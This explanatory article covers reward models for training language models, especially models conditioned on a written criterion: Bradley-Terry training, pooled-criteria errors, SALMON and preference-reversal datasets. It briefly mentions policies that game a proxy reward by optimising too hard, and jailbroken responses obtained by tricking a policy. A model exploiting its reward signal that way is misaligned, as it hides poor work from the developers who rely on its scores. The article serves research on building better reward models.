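# Reward models conditioned on a prompt or a stated criterion

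## What a reward model does and what it is given

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the outputs of another model, or picks the better of two. Developers use it to train the other model or to choose among that model's existing outputs. The reward models discussed below mostly judge text that large language models write in response to requests.

Developers need a learned judge because most requests have no correct answer to check a response against. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no formula measures whether a condolence letter is tactful. People can still read two letters and choose the more tactful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such choices, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect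 people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model gives each response a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard against it produces responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

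The other use is to select among responses without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The training data record which of two responses a person preferred, while the reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), gives

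P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Call the prompt x, the response a person chose y₁, and the one they rejected y₂. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. This effect is strongest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss,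 so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, which complicates adding up scores on several criteria.

The loss also ignores how strongly the person preferred the winner. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to account for this by subtracting a margin inside σ, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its gains diminished at larger scale.

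### Response, prompt and criterion

The r in the loss above takes two inputs, but a reward model can take fewer or more. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the response is "Ten minutes." A score based on the response alone, r(y), cannot reflect whether this is a decent answer, because the score would be the same if the prompt were about boiling spinach, where ten minutes is poor advice, or "How do I poach an egg?", which the response doesn't answer. Such a score can measure only what shows in the response itself, such as its length, spelling or abusive language. Adding the prompt gives r(x, y), the standard form in RLHF. A model of this form is a prompt-only reward model.

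A second response to the egg question might spend three paragraphs on how egg size and altitude change the timing, and how to cool the egg so that the shell comes off. Both responses are correct, but someone standing at the stove wants the short one, and someone learning to cook may well want the long one. The prompt doesn't specify which to prefer, so a prompt-only model's ranking will follow whatever the people who labelled its training data tended to like. A written criterion can specify the preference. The first response ranks higher under "prefer the shorter correct answer", and the second ranks higher under "prefer the answer that teaches a beginner more". A model that also takes the criterion c as input is a conditioned reward model, and its score has the form r(c, x, y).

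*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about products. A customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, and developers with a prompt-only reward model typically have to collect new preference data and retrain it for each product. The paper also criticizes most preference datasets for recording which response raters preferred but not why. The model then has to infer the raters' criterion from the preferred responses, and it can settle on the wrong one, usually length.

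Users can put their preference into the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. One of its seed prompts is about the definition of "armed robbery", and the candidate responses include a terse, highly formal one and a long, casual one. To make either of them the right choice, the benchmark has to replace the generic prompt with a more specific one, either a request for a precise legal definition or a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. The same information can therefore go in the prompt x or the criterion c, but the policy receives the prompt before generating a response, whereas the criterion can be given to the reward model alone.

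Existing reward models had limited success when Zhou and Li stated the preference in the prompt. They tested 24 configurations on groups of four responses, only one of which fitted the prompt. The best configuration picked that response 49.27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the instances, so some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Even so, a reward model can receive a prompt without its score depending on the prompt in the right way.

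### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a single score in one pass, without giving a reason. Developers build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The language model processes the prompt followed by the response, and the layer converts its internal representation at the last token (the last word fragment of the text) into the score. Developers train the language model and the layer together with the Bradley-Terry loss.

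A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, and a program reads the score out of it. A typical judge prompt, printed in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), requests a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, in a fixed format. *IRPM* (2026) expresses the procedure as a product of two probabilities:

p(critique, score | x, y) = p(critique | x, y) · p(score | x, y, critique).

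The model first writes a critique of the response, and the score then depends on the prompt, the response and the critique. Some developers use the probability that the model assigns to a particular token, such as the one that names the preferred response, instead of a written score.

A judge prompt nearly always contains a criterion. The prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and appropriate level of detail, without indicating which should count for more when they conflict. A generative model is therefore already conditioned on a criterion, even if a vague one, and anyone can change it by editing the prompt. A standard scalar model receives a criterion only if its developers add one to the input.

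The evidence on which type judges better is mixed. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward model tests, and scalar models also led in Zhou and Li's results. But the generative models in *RMGAP* were largely general-purpose chat models with a judge prompt, while the scalar models had been trained specifically to score, so that comparison reflects differences in training as much as in form. *RRC* (2026) compares the two types after training on the same preference data. The generative models rank responses significantly better but bring only marginal gains when their scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. According to *RRC*, this is because generative models usually learn to make comparative verdicts, and developers then use the probability of the verdict token as a score. When the model reasons in writing first, that probability often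 collapses and no longer measures how good the response is.

### Scoring one response, two, or a whole list

Reward models also differ in how many responses they look at together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise model as one that assigns each response an independent score, and a pairwise model as one that takes two responses and returns the better. A listwise model reads the whole group and ranks or scores all of it in one pass. The cost depends heavily on this choice, as Yu and colleagues work out for a group of k responses to one prompt:

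| Scoring | Responses per call | Calls for k responses | Calls for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | k | 10 |
| Pairwise | 2 | k(k − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Listwise | k | 1 | 1 |

Ten responses is a realistic number. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, often samples about that many for each prompt and compares their rewards. The figure of 45 assumes that every response is compared with every other. A knock-out tournament finds a single winner in nine comparisons, but GRPO needs a reward for all ten responses. Some pairwise judges also write long reasoning for every comparison and sample it several times, which multiplies the computation further. The single listwise call takes less computation, though it is long because the amount of text still grows in proportion to k.

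A reward model can be trained on one format and score in another. A scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from pairs of responses but scores pointwise, one response at a time, so a response's score doesn't depend on the others in the group. A listwise score can depend on them, because the model receives the responses together.

A judge can do better when it sees the competing responses together. Zhou and Li found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked the fitting response above an unfitting one in 43.77% of pairs as a pointwise judge and 58.23% as a listwise judge. The pointwise result is below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because of ties. A judge that writes coarse numerical grades often gives two responses the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as a miss. Yu and colleagues also criticize pointwise scoring for overlooking relative differences between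 responses, but they credit it with producing widely spread scores, which give reinforcement learning a stronger signal.

### Where the idea of a conditioned reward came from

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, an early paper on rewards that depend on language, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to move coloured blocks around a small grid. The agent had to follow instructions, such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. Normally someone has to write a program that checks the grid against every possible instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues replaced this program with a learned model D(c, s), which takes an instruction c and an image of the grid in state s and outputs the probability that s satisfies c. The agent earns a reward of 1 when that probability is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

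The reward model was trained on a dataset of instructions paired with finished grids as positive examples, and on states the agent had reached as negative examples. As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, and labelling those states as negative trains the reward model on wrong labels. To address this, the agent's states were ranked by the reward model's output, and only the lowest-ranked ones were used as negatives. Keeping the bottom quarter worked best.

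A single model of this kind covered 990 instructions. The agent trained with it succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent with access to the true reward. In a separate run, the researchers held back a tenth of the instructions during training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. The held-back instructions came from the same small formal grammar, so this run tested generalisation to new combinations of familiar parts. The best results required more than 100,000 examples. Another experiment changed how some instructions had to be carried out without changing what they required. The researchers made red squares immovable, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training of the agent with the original reward model, kept frozen, raised it to 69.3%.

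In this set-up, the agent and the reward model received the same instruction, so it served as both the prompt and the criterion, which later work separated.

Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, made the idea part of a wider programme the same year. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to learn what the user wants, then using reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. They assumed that, for many tasks, outcomes are easier to judge than to produce. To help reward models scale, they suggested, among other things, conditioning the reward on natural language instructions, which would serve as human-readable task labels. These instructions would reach the system through a separate, privileged channel, which should make them easier to protect and harder to spoof than instructions that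 arrive among the agent's ordinary observations.

Leike and colleagues hoped that making language a central part of the system's architecture and training would bring further benefits. People could give feedback more efficiently in words. The reward model might generalise better, and in ways that people find easier to predict. If its training covered the space of written paragraphs densely enough, truly unfamiliar inputs might become rare. The model might also become easier to interpret, but they warned that by default its internal representations might not correspond neatly to short expressions in natural language. Developers would probably have to train for that correspondence specifically, without teaching the model to produce rationalisations.

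Researchers then applied the idea to language models. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (2022) had a reward model that read a written rule together with the conversation, and the SALMON project (2023) introduced "instructable reward models", which follow explicit instructions about what to reward. Yu and colleagues note that SALMON's developers released neither the reward model's weights nor its training data, and did not systematically study how well it adapted to new principles. Their model, RewardAnything, computes a score S(P, Q, X) from a principle, a prompt and a response, which is r(c, x, y) in different notation.

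## Adding the criterion to the input, and why one model can then score several

A language model receives one continuous text, so developers combine the three inputs of r(c, x, y) using a template. The template has a slot for each input, and a program fills the slots before each call to the reward model.

### What can go beside the response

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, print several such templates. The fullest is for Prometheus 2, an open model that judges responses against a rubric. This is its layout, with the instructions reworded and the egg question filled in:

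```
Task:              Below are an instruction, two responses, a reference
                   answer and a rubric. Write feedback on both responses,
                   judging by the rubric alone. Then pick A or B.
Instruction:       How long should I boil an egg?
Response A:        Ten minutes.
Response B:        [three paragraphs on egg size, altitude and cooling]
Reference answer:  Ten to twelve minutes for a hard-boiled egg.
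Rubric:            Prefer the shorter correct answer.
Feedback:
```

The model continues the text from the last line, and a program extracts the letter from its output. Pitis and colleagues had no reference answers for their data, so they marked the reference-answer slot as omitted.

The instruction slot holds the originating prompt, which can be a one-line question or a conversation of many turns. The whole template has to fit within a maximum length. In *RLBFF*, an NVIDIA project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their scalar reward models on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, including the conversation, the response and the criterion.

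A system message can be part of the prompt or act as the criterion. If a company's system message tells its chatbot to be brief, the policy receives that message as part of the prompt, and the reward model must also receive it because the product's users should get brief responses. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, describes using system prompts as criteria. The developers wrote different system prompts for different kinds of preference data and put the appropriate one before the prompt and response when the reward model scored them. The policy and the other models in the training loop never received these system prompts.

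The criterion can be very short. Wang and colleagues trained on 1,414 distinct principles, and 55% of them are single words such as "clarity". The hard part is finding one that suits the prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a small test of how much a suitable criterion helps. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test item and scored the responses by them, and the researchers kept only the principles whose scores agreed with the known right answer. Judges did barely better with principles they had written themselves than with none, but the filtered principles helped significantly. One judge scored 64.0 on a set of hard chat comparisons with its own principles and 68.0 with the filtered ones. Because the filter relied on the right answers, the test doesn't provide a way to find a suitable criterion for a new prompt.

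Another drawback is sensitivity to wording. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, warn that a small change to a prompt can reverse a language model's result, and a criterion is part of the prompt.

A rubric contains several criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward from a rubric with K criteria as

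r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y),

where s is the score on one criterion and each w is a weight. A developer can put the whole rubric into one input and let the model do the weighing, or score each criterion in its own call and add up the results. The first takes one call per response. The second takes K, so eight responses and six criteria need 48 calls, but it shows which criterion lowered a score. Yu and colleagues allow something in between, since a principle in their set-up can itself combine several criteria in an order of priority. Rubrics also differ in scope. Someone can write one set of criteria for all prompts, or a person or model can write a new set for each prompt, which fits better and costs more.

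A reference answer gives the reward model knowledge that it may lack. But somebody has to supply one for each prompt, and some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no single right answer. A reference can also mislead a judge that treats it as complete. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) includes a guideline for judging answers to questions about a set of passages, and much of it deals with this problem. The person who wrote the reference may have worked from different passages. A judge following the guideline therefore accepts an answer that the passages support even if the reference lacks it, and doesn't require an answer from the reference that the passages don't support. Wang and colleagues describe a cruder version of the problem in automatic checkers, which can mark "180 minutes" wrong because the reference has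 "3 hours". A language model can usually recognise that the two are equal.

Wang and colleagues' own template for scalar scoring is much shorter than the one above. It consists of the conversation, then a request to judge whether the response satisfies a named principle, with only Yes or No as the answer. The reward is

r(c, x, y) = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and No a probability of 0.1, the reward is 2.20. If the probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The model produces only one token, which takes under a tenth of a second, while the reasoning judges in the same comparison take more than ten seconds.

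In this template the criterion comes after the conversation, while Pitis and colleagues put it first in their own reward model's template. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so when the criterion comes last, the computation for the conversation is the same under every criterion, and a developer can store and reuse it. Putting the criterion first lets the model take it into account while processing the response.

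### What the criterion selects

For a fixed criterion c, r(c, x, y) is a function of the prompt x and response y, like the score of a prompt-only model. Changing c gives a different function without changing the model's weights, so one model can score responses by many criteria.

This works because the functions share most of their computation. To score "Ten minutes." under "prefer the shorter correct answer", the model has to work out that the question is about eggs in their shells, that the reply gives a duration, and that the duration is sensible. It needs the same understanding under "prefer the answer that teaches a beginner more". The criteria differ only in which qualities raise the score once the model has understood the exchange. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) cites this need for broad language ability as the reason developers always build reward models on pretrained language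 models. That ability comes from pretraining on huge amounts of text, and the labels for a single criterion could not supply it.

Learning many criteria could still make a model worse at each of them. To test this, Wang and colleagues took their model trained on many principles, had it score everything on "accuracy of information" alone, and compared it with a model trained only on "helpfulness". On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the model trained on many principles scored 81.9% and the single-principle model 79.9%. On JudgeBench, a similar test with harder questions, they scored 70.9% and 71.4%. Training on many principles therefore did no visible harm, but the comparison slightly favors the model trained that way, because both benchmarks mostly test correctness, which is closer to accuracy than to helpfulness.

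### What happens when labels from two criteria are mixed

A reward model that doesn't receive the criterion still learns from people who had one in mind. Suppose raters compare responses A and B to one prompt. Criterion 1 guides 60% of the labels, and raters who follow it prefer A with probability 0.9. Criterion 2 guides the other 40%, and raters who follow it prefer A with probability 0.1. If the dataset doesn't record the criterion, the share of labels in favour of A is

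0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. When a share p of the labels favours A, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p / (1 − p)). For the pooled labels this gives a gap of 0.32. A model that receives the criterion can learn a separate gap for each one:

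| Labels | Share preferring A | Best score gap | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.58 | +0.32 | 0.680 |
| Criterion 1 | 0.90 | +2.20 | 0.325 |
| Criterion 2 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.325 |

A model that always gave both responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so the pooled model has learned almost nothing. Its gap of 0.32 looks like a mild preference for A, which no rater in the example has. The model ranks A first for everyone, and that ranking agrees with only 10% of the labels under criterion 2.

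More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because 0.680 is the lowest loss that any single gap can reach. *MiCRo* (2025) proves more generally that when labels come from a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that more capacity can't remove. The lower bound on this error rises as the groups' preferences diverge.

Pooling can have stranger effects when there are more than two responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the raters but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to learn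 any scores.

Suppose we add a third response, C, and remove the noise. The 60% now rank A over B over C, and the 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and C in all of them, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A would have come first without C in the comparisons.

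The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Income is hidden context, so a model trained on the pooled answers learns to show less about the grant, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who depend on it.

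Mixed criteria also occur in real training data. In one part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Developers who train one reward model on both parts without marking which is which face the problem shown in the table above. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose leaving the criterion hidden but having the model estimate a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution may mean that the raters' criteria conflict. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the reward model preferred far fewer jailbroken responses, which are harmful answers that a user gets by tricking the policy.

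Pitis and colleagues object that a distribution of scores doesn't determine which response should be preferred. They propose stating or inferring the context, then judging the responses in that context. This requires training data that includes the criterion used for each label, and someone has to choose a criterion each time the model is used.

### Choosing the criterion and judging by it

Pitis and colleagues explain the problem using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is basic if the person means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, preference labels are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better etiquette advice may depend on where the user lives. They cite evidence that human raters agree only about 65% of the time, and part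 of the disagreement may arise because raters assume different circumstances.

Their analysis splits a reward model's error into two parts. Suppose c is the criterion that really applies and ĉ the one that the reward model uses. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two responses under c, and let Δ̂_c and Δ̂_ĉ be the model's estimates under each criterion. The error in the final comparison then satisfies

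|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the model's error with the correct criterion. The second is how much its verdict changes when it uses ĉ instead. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Δ̂_c and applying the triangle inequality.

In the two-criterion example, suppose criterion 2 applies, so the true gap is −2.20. A model that judges perfectly but receives criterion 1 returns +2.20, and its error of 4.40 comes entirely from the wrong criterion. If another model receives criterion 2 but responds to it too weakly and returns −1.50, its error of 0.70 comes entirely from judging. The developer has to fix the first error by changing how the criterion is chosen and the second by training the reward model further.

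Often several criteria could reasonably apply to a prompt. Pitis and colleagues then give each criterion a probability p(c | x), and the model has its own estimate p̂(c | x). The bound becomes

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(c | x) · |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + Σ |Δ̂_c| · |p(c | x) − p̂(c | x)|,

where both sums run over the criteria and Δ is the average of the gaps weighted by probability. With the 60/40 split, Δ is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.44. A model that judges perfectly but assumes an 80/20 split gets 1.32. The difference of 0.88 is exactly what the second sum gives. The average gap of 0.44 also differs from the 0.32 that pooled training produced, because pooled training averages the raters' choices and only then converts the result into a gap.

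A more detailed context makes judging easier but is harder to choose. With no context, the model has to judge from the prompt alone. If the context states the preferred response, judging is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and their tests gave it some support. Short, specific criteria helped more than descriptions of the user's situation, which helped more than one profile applied to every prompt.

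The inequality holds for any model, so it can't show that conditioning lowers the total error. That depends on whether someone can choose the criterion more accurately than a prompt-only model can guess it. A developer who knows what a product is for can write the criterion once, but in open-ended chat a person or model has to infer it from very little information. Pitis and colleagues suggest that a prompt has fewer sensible contexts than possible responses. If so, raters' time might be better spent writing down the context than ranking responses to ambiguous prompts.

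### Three ways to build a model for several criteria

The most direct way to keep criteria apart is to train a separate reward model for each one, instead of conditioning one model on text. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Safe RLHF, which used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and so eased the conflict between the two aims. Meta's Llama 2 team also trained separate models. But Cai and colleagues point out that adapting a language model to K purposes means storing K sets of changed weights, and the InternLM2 team complains that every extra model slows down reinforcement learning.

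A second design uses one language model with a separate output for each criterion, such as one number for accuracy and another for clarity. Developers usually train these outputs on numerical ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows why training on ratings of single responses can also help a model compare responses. If the squared error of each predicted score is small, the predicted difference between two responses can't be far from the true difference, which limits how often the model ranks them in the wrong order. One pass through the model produces all the scores, but the list of criteria is fixed when training begins, and the model never receives their wording.

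The third design is the conditioned reward model, which takes the criterion as text. The InternLM2 team trained one on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from fields including dialogue, poetry, coding and mathematics. They started from a model already trained to follow instructions, expecting that it would also follow the system prompts that contain the criteria.

| | Separate models | One output per criterion | Criterion as text |
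|---|---|---|---|
| To get a score on a new criterion | New labels and a new model | New labels and a new output | A new sentence |
| To score K criteria | K models, one pass each | One model, one pass | One model, K passes |
| What ties the score to the criterion | The model's training labels | The output's training labels | The text, if the model has learned to use it |

The text design can also learn from criteria that have very few labels. Wang and colleagues had about 33,000 labels for 1,414 principles, an average of roughly 23 each. That is far too few to train a separate model for each principle, and not many for a separate output. A model that receives the principle as text can apply what it learned about "clarity" to "clarity of guidance". Adding the principles did not make training take longer. Their scalar model took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, compared with 30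 hours for a standard Bradley-Terry model, although the version that reasons before it answers took 512 hours.

A score on a new criterion may have little to do with that criterion, despite the advantage text appears to have in the first row of the table. The input slot accepts any sentence, even one in a language the model can't interpret, and the model still outputs a score. Training may not have taught the model to use the slot. The model can learn a function that ignores c, and training moves it away from that function only if doing so lowers the loss.

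How much a model gains from using the criterion depends on how much preferences differ between criteria in the data. In the mixture example, using the criterion lowered the average loss from 0.680 to 0.325. Now suppose that raters under criterion 2 also prefer A, with probability 0.8. The pooled share preferring A becomes 0.86, and the best possible loss is 0.405 without the criterion and 0.395 with it, so the model gains almost nothing by learning to use the criterion. Many real criteria agree in this way, because a good response tends to be clear, accurate and relevant all at once.

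Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not use a stated principle as intended. They built a test called PrincipleBench, in which one response satisfies a stated principle and the other doesn't. Their scalar model scored 91.6%, but a Bradley-Terry model that never received the principle scored 89.5%. For the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, their appendix lists the principle as "ethical compliance", an odd choice for logic problems. The scalar model got 74.5% of them right with that principle and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". The appendix may contain an error, but if it is correct, the principle's wording affected the scores through something other than its meaning. Pitis and colleagues also found that models sometimes ignore an added context altogether.

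### Instructions and camera images

The same design works for scoring things other than text. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for robot arms that takes two camera images and a written goal, such as opening a door, and returns a score for the robot's progress. Such scores normally come from a hand-written formula that uses the exact positions of all the objects, which are available in a simulator but not to a real robot.

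Two pretrained networks, which stay frozen, convert the images and the goal into lists of numbers. Only a small network on top of them learns to score. In its first three layers, the goal changes the calculation directly. If h is the list of numbers in a layer, the network replaces it with

γ(g) ⊙ h + β(g),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry and another small network computes γ and β from the goal g. A feature of the image can thus count heavily under one instruction and not at all under another. In a language model the criterion acts through many more layers, so it's harder to see how it selects the function, but here the selection is written into the architecture.

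Krack and colleagues trained the model on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks, using the simulator's formula to determine which moment was better. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with the score gap divided by a constant. They chose tasks that come in opposite versions, such as opening and closing a door. An image of a half-open door is good or bad depending on the instruction, so the model can't ignore the instruction.

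New wordings of known goals reduced the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by only 0.002. The researchers had expected this, since they trained with several wordings per task and the frozen text network had already learned from a lot of language.

The model did much worse on a new task. It had learned to score opening a drawer, and when the researchers asked it to score closing one, its accuracy on pairs was 0.51, about what guessing would give, compared with 0.93 for opening. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's formula, which gives almost no credit until the drawer is shut, while the model's scores rise gradually. In runs with random movements, the true reward is nearly always zero, so there is little for the model to match. If they left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, as they did elsewhere, this explains only part of the result.

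The model did better on runs by a competent robot. Its ordering of the moments in these runs scored 0.94 for opening and 0.72 for closing, where 1 is a perfect match with the true order and −1 is a complete reversal, so the model generalised partly to the new instruction. Its training had included drawers and the closing of doors, windows and taps, but never the closing of a drawer. Bahdanau and colleagues' block-moving agent handled new combinations of familiar words, but its reward model had learned from hundreds of instructions in a far simpler world.

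## Training the model so that the criterion changes the score

Krack and colleagues trained their robot model on opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a door, so it had to use its instruction. Most preference data for language models contains no such opposites. One response often wins under every criterion, and the model can then leave the criterion unused without raising its loss.

### Removing the shortcut

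Preference Bench, a test that GPT-4 wrote, comes close to this situation. It has 1,998 comparisons, each with its own rubric, and Pitis and colleagues ran reward models on it with and without the rubrics. A 7-billion-parameter scalar model built on Mistral picked the right response 89.4% of the time without the rubrics and 91.5% with them. Prometheus 2, which had been trained on the same kind of data, scored 95.0% without them and 95.1% with them. The researchers then told Prometheus 2, in the criterion, that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. It still chose the original winner in 71.1% of comparisons.

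Preference reversal pairs prevent the model from fitting the training data while ignoring the criterion. The same prompt and the same two responses appear twice in the data, with a different criterion and the opposite winner each time. If the model ignores the criterion, the two labels contradict each other, and the lowest loss it can reach is 0.693, by giving both responses the same score. At that point, the two examples push response A's score equally hard in opposite directions, so only a change that depends on the criterion can lower the loss further. A model that scores response A 3 points above response B under the criterion that favors A, and 3 points below it under the other, has a loss of 0.049.

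The share of reversal pairs in the data also matters. Suppose a share q of the training pairs come from reversals, the rest have the same winner under every criterion, and the labels contain no errors. A model that ignores the criterion can then reduce its average loss to 0.693q. If q is 5%, that loss is 0.035, so learning to use the criterion can lower it only slightly.

### Labels for each rule, and principles with their opposites

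For Sparrow, the criterion-specific labels came from people. Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had participants converse with the agent, collected judgements on individual written rules, and built a separate rule reward model. Each label applies to a conversation and a rule together. A polite reply that gives medical advice would break a rule against medical advice but follow a rule against insults. If people judge it under both rules, the same text gets two different labels, and a model can't predict both without the rule as input. The drawback is that every rule needs its own human judgements.

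In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a language model to produce the labels instead. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the initial policy and asked the same policy which was better according to a single principle. The preference score is the difference between the log probabilities of answering A and answering B. Language models often favour one position, so they swapped the responses, asked again and averaged the two scores. They repeated this for every principle, giving each pair of responses one score per principle.

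Each training example for the reward model then gets a random subset of the principles. The researchers randomly replace some of these principles with negative versions they wrote. The principle with the largest score difference decides which response counts as the winner.

Suppose response A is "Ten minutes." and response B is a correct three-paragraph answer, with invented scores for A of +2.0 on conciseness and −1.2 on teaching value. If the subset contains both principles, A wins because 2.0 is larger than 1.2. If conciseness appears in its negative form and this reverses its score, both principles favour B, so B wins. Negating a principle can therefore produce reversal pairs from existing responses.

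Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, also used a language model to label responses according to written principles. But Sun and colleagues point out that the principles were used only to produce the labels. The reward model never received them, so it had the problem of mixed criteria described in the previous section.

SALMON's labels also have weaknesses. Only one principle in each subset determines the winner, so the labels don't show how to weigh several principles against each other. The negative versions of the principles can also be odd. The one for conciseness describes a response that avoids answering the question, rather than a long response, so a model trained on it learns something about evasion and perhaps little about length. Sun and colleagues also wanted negative principles so that the model would understand prohibitions, which they used later when training the policy.

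### Pairs built to reverse

Pitis and colleagues made a dataset called RPR, for "reasonable preference reversal", in which every example has a reversed partner. They began with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and left out prompts with an explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, with a different response clearly better under each criterion. Both responses had to be good, and both criteria had to be ones a sizeable share of people might hold.

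One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favours verified facts about nutrition and history, and the second favours discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. Each response meets one of the two criteria. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo ruled out criteria that were direct opposites, such as brevity and detail, and criteria about superficial features.

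GPT-4 Turbo then checked every proposal against a list of requirements, with instructions to reject doubtful cases. About 32,000 prompts remained. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a short scenario for each criterion that implied it without stating it, such as a student entering a business competition. After another round of filtering, the dataset had 10,167 reversal pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

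The researchers fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on roughly 34,000 examples from the criteria, the scenarios and UltraFeedback. These are its accuracies before and after, where "context" means a criterion, a scenario or a system prompt:

| Test | Before, no context | Before, with context | After, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
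| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The 51% in the first column is close to chance, which confirms that the RPR pairs can hardly be judged without the criterion. The second column shows that a model without this training can already use a criterion fairly well, presumably because of the language model it is built on. Fine-tuning adds a lot, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote and labelled both the training and the test pairs, so the near-perfect scores partly reflect a match in style. The gain of 10.8 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence, because another team made that data.

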